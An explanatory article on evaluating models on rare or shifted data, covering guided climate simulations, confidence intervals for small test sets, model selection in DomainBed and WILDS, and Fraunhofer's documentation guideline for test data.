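PlaSim needs so little computing power that Lancelin and colleagues could check the result against 50,000 ordinary simulations. Their 400 guided simulations gave accurate return periods of up to 50,000 years, while 400 ordinary ones were accurate only up to about 50 years. For events with a return period of 10,000 years, the method was more than 100 times as efficient by most of their measures. The exception was the precision of the probability estimates for France, where the advantage peaked at 25 times and fell to about 10 times for the rarest events.

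When Lancelin and colleagues used the emulator alone to simulate 50,000 summers, it gave the wrong return periods even for events that happen about once a decade. It still worked as a guide because it only had to rank the simulations by how promising they were. PlaSim calculated the weather, so a bad ranking would waste computing time but wouldn't put the emulator's mistakes into the simulated heat waves.

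### Could the generated weather happen?

Either method can only be as realistic as the model that calculates the weather. The risk is greater for the altered hurricane, because gradient descent searches for anything that lowers the pressure in NeuralGCM, including a flaw in the model. (Attackers use the same kind of search to find small changes to an image that fool a classifier.)

Hakim and Agrawal checked for this by running the altered starting conditions through two finer versions of NeuralGCM, whose neural networks were trained separately. The storm reached 927 hPa in one and 929 hPa in the other, in nearly the same place. So a quirk of one network can't explain the result, although all three versions share the same basic design. They also compared the trough with weather-balloon records that go back to the early 1960s. At one point its temperature was −22°C, slightly colder than the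 records for that date and hour at two stations in Virginia (−21°C and −20°C). However, the temperature at one of the stations had fallen to −23°C two days earlier in the season.

The largest doubt comes from the simulated hurricane, which was too weak. NeuralGCM's grid points were 2.8° apart, too far to represent a hurricane's core. The real Fiona had a central pressure of around 930 to 935 hPa during those two days, but the storm in the unaltered forecast was at 985 to 990 hPa for most of that time. Hakim and Agrawal acknowledge that the surrounding weather may appear important because the simulated storm was so weak, and they recommend repeating the forecast in a conventional high-resolution model.

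They also started 1,000 forecasts from random temperature changes of similar average size, and none produced anything like the altered storm. By the rule of three, fewer than about 0.3% of such changes would produce one. This figure isn't the storm's probability in nature, because random changes to a single day in 2022 don't represent how real weather varies.

The heat waves have better statistical support, but only within PlaSim. The guided simulations showed the same pressure patterns before and during French heat waves as the 50,000 ordinary ones. Lancelin and colleagues say this doesn't address how well PlaSim represents rare events in the real world. Researchers could compare PlaSim's heat waves with station records for return periods of 10 to 50 years, where observations exist. Agreement wouldn't prove that its 10,000-year heat waves are realistic, but disagreement would be a strong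 reason to doubt them.

A generated storm also has no observed outcome, so if a tester gives the altered conditions to another weather model and it forecasts 950 hPa instead of 919, either model could be wrong. Calculating the outcome with several independent physics-based models would give a more trustworthy answer if they agree, and would show that there isn't one if they don't.

The test would also need ordinary generated storms, which could come from the 1,000 random forecasts. They would show whether the tested model has trouble with generated data in general or predicts landfall every time.

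### What 20 cases can show

All these methods can turn a few independent events into thousands of files. Suppose the developers have 20 crash scenes with 50 frames each, and the model gets every frame right in 14 scenes and every frame wrong in the other six. It scores 70% on 1,000 frames, but in effect it has passed 14 of 20 tests.

The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the true accuracy:

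[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p̂ is the observed accuracy, n is the number of independent cases, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p̂ = 0.7 and n = 20, the interval runs from about 48% to 85%. With 1,000 independent frames, it would run from 67% to 73%.

Results within a scene usually agree only partly. If each scene has m frames and the correlation between the results of two frames from the same scene is ρ, the effective number of cases is roughly

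n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 1,000 frames, m = 50 and ρ = 0.5, this gives about 39 independent cases and an interval from 54% to 82%. Adding a copy of every frame with artificial rain would double the number of files but hardly change the number of independent cases.

Twenty scenes are still enough to show that the model does worse on sideways scenes. It was right for 95% of the validation frames, while the upper end of even the widest interval is 85%. But the developers can't tell from twenty scenes whether the model gets half or most of them right. To estimate its accuracy to within 5 points, they would need about 320 independent scenes.

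### Three ways to choose a model

A test set can also lose its value if developers use it, instead of validation data, to choose among versions of a model trained with different settings. With validation data from the training distribution, developers may choose a version that does badly after a shift. But if the validation data come from the test distribution, the test no longer measures how well the model performs on a kind of data not used in its development.

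Researchers often failed to report how they chose a model's settings, which is partly why Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed. For each data set, they held out one domain, such as the sketches in PACS, and trained on the others. They compared three ways of choosing among 20 random settings.

- *Training-domain validation* holds back some examples from each training domain and picks the version with the best accuracy on them. It assumes that the test data will be similar to the training data.
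- *Leave-one-domain-out validation* trains without one of the training domains, scores the model on that domain, and repeats this for each of them. It picks the settings with the best average and retrains on all the training domains. It assumes that the training and test domains are like random draws from one larger collection of domains.
- *Test-domain validation* picks the version with the best accuracy on examples from the hidden domain.

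The whole study required training 45,900 networks. The table shows average accuracies for ordinary training and for *invariant risk minimization* (IRM), a method for finding features for which the same classifier is best in every training domain. The middle column is calculated from the published scores.

| How the model was chosen | Ordinary training, seven data sets | Ordinary training, without Colored MNIST | Ordinary training, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
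|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain | 67.0% | 69.5% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.8% | 68.7% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Test-domain | 68.9% | 70.7% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

Leave-one-domain-out validation looks clearly worse than training-domain validation mostly because of Colored MNIST, which has only three domains. With one domain held out for testing and another for validation, each model trained on a single domain and could not learn that the link between colour and digit can change.

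The last column shows how much the choice of validation data can matter. On Colored MNIST, IRM and ordinary training were practically equal with training-domain validation, but IRM was nearly 12 points ahead with test-domain validation. A paper that reported only the second result could present IRM as a large improvement, although achieving it requires labelled examples from the test domain.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider test-domain validation a valid way to compare methods. They ask researchers to label such results clearly and to limit access to the test domain. In their own experiments, they scored each method on the test domain only 20 times, once for each setting, and didn't use those scores to decide when to stop training. They also recommend that anyone who proposes a training method for shifted data specify how to choose its settings.

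### How choosing on the test set inflates the score

If developers use the test cases to choose a version of a model, its score on them will tend to overstate its accuracy, because the choice favors versions that scored well by luck. Suppose they have 20 versions of the driving model, all with a true accuracy of 70%, and score each on the same 20 independent scenes. If the versions make their errors independently, the best score will average about 88%. With 1,000 independent frames, it would average about 73%. Real versions share many errors, so the overestimate would usually be smaller.

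Developers can avoid this by choosing a version on some scenes of overturned vehicles and testing it on others. DomainBed did the equivalent with its hidden domain, using 20% of the images to choose and the other 80% for the final score. But the split doesn't make the test domain unfamiliar again, because the developers have still picked the version that handles overturned vehicles best. Its score is therefore weak evidence of how it would do on a kind of obstacle that had no influence on the choice.

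### Validation data with a different shift

Koh and colleagues gave many of the WILDS data sets a validation set that is shifted in a similar way to the test set but comes from different domains. In iWildCam, the training, validation and test pictures come from three separate groups of cameras. In FMoW, the validation images date from 2013 to 2015, between the training and test years. Developers can then choose a model that performs well on new cameras or later years without using the test cameras or years.

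A shifted validation set helps when several versions of a model do equally well on familiar data, so training-domain validation can't separate them, but differ on shifted data. In WILDS, choosing models with the shifted validation set gave similar or better OOD accuracy than choosing them with familiar data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had instead found that training-domain validation worked better than validating on a left-out domain. Koh and colleagues suggest that the number of domains may explain the difference. WILDS data sets usually have many similar domains, so accuracy on one group of cameras is a good predictor of accuracy on another. The data sets in DomainBed, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used, have a few very different domains, and the best settings for recognising cartoons may not be the best for photographs. The two studies also used somewhat different procedures.

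Koh and colleagues chose settings for shifted data and used the same settings for their ID comparisons. This made the ID scores slightly lower than they could have been, so the measured performance gaps were slightly too small.

Choosing a version of a model by its accuracy on in-distribution (ID) validation data tends to work where Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that ID and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy rise together. On the subset of Terra Incognita where the two had a correlation of −0.77, this approach would tend to pick one of the versions with the worst OOD accuracy. The methods in ODP-Bench (2025), which predict accuracy from unlabelled data, would be little help with natural shifts.

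The driving model's developers could use jackknifed lorries and fallen cargo for validation and keep overturned vehicles for the test. Both sets would then contain similarly unusual obstacles, but the developers would not be choosing a version of the model by its performance on overturned vehicles. All frames from one accident should stay in the same set, since a crash can involve both a jackknifed lorry and an overturned car.

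### What repeated use costs

A test set can gradually turn into validation data. Suppose the developers see the 70% score, add more training images of large obstacles and test again. If they keep the change because the score rose, they have used the sideways frames to help choose the model. After 30 such rounds, a score of 90% may partly reflect changes that suit these frames. The frames are as far from the training images as before, but the score no longer shows how the model handles something its developers haven't prepared for.

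Reusing a test set doesn't always make its results much less reliable. Results on ImageNetV2 showed little sign that years of tuning on the same ImageNet images had changed the ranking of models. But the original ImageNet test set had 50,000 images, and luck can affect scores far more on a collection of 20 storms or crash scenes.

Limiting how many scores developers receive reduces the problem. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also mention adding random noise to each reported score, a technique from *differential privacy*, so developers learn less about individual test cases. On a very small set, enough noise to protect the cases could hide a real improvement. The developers of the driving model could also divide their scenes into several sealed sets and open a new one only for a major version, but each test would then have fewer scenes.

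### What Fraunhofer's catalog asks developers to record

Outsiders can judge whether a test is independent only if the developers document how they made and used the data. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) sets out what an assessor should ask for. It is a catalog for developers and auditors of AI systems from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS.

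The catalog requires developers to document where their training and test data came from and who or what produced the labels. They have to state whether the two sets come from the same distribution or differ significantly, and describe how they prevented overlap, for example with a method that finds near copies. They should also document a search for *corner cases*, which are difficult or very rare inputs that the system should still handle. The catalog's example is a ball that rolls onto the road from behind a parked vehicle.

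Poretschkin and colleagues use "out of distribution" more narrowly, for inputs outside the application domain, which the system isn't expected to process correctly. The OOD tests in their catalog therefore measure whether the system detects such inputs, not whether it generalizes to them. A driving model should recognize an overturned lorry, so the sideways frames would be corner cases under the catalog, even if the training data contained nothing like them.

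If the developers can't cover all such inputs, or if the detector must handle inputs that nobody anticipated, the catalog calls for artificial OOD data. The developers split their data by meaning, by statistical properties or by a network's internal features, and justify the choice. They then treat one part as outside the application domain, retrain the same model on the rest, and test whether the detector flags the part they left out. They have to record the results and explain why they skipped any splits.

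The developers must also record whether they changed the test data, the model or the detector during these tests, for instance because the results were poor. If the record shows that they replaced 200 of the 1,000 frames after a bad result, an assessor can ask what was wrong with those frames.
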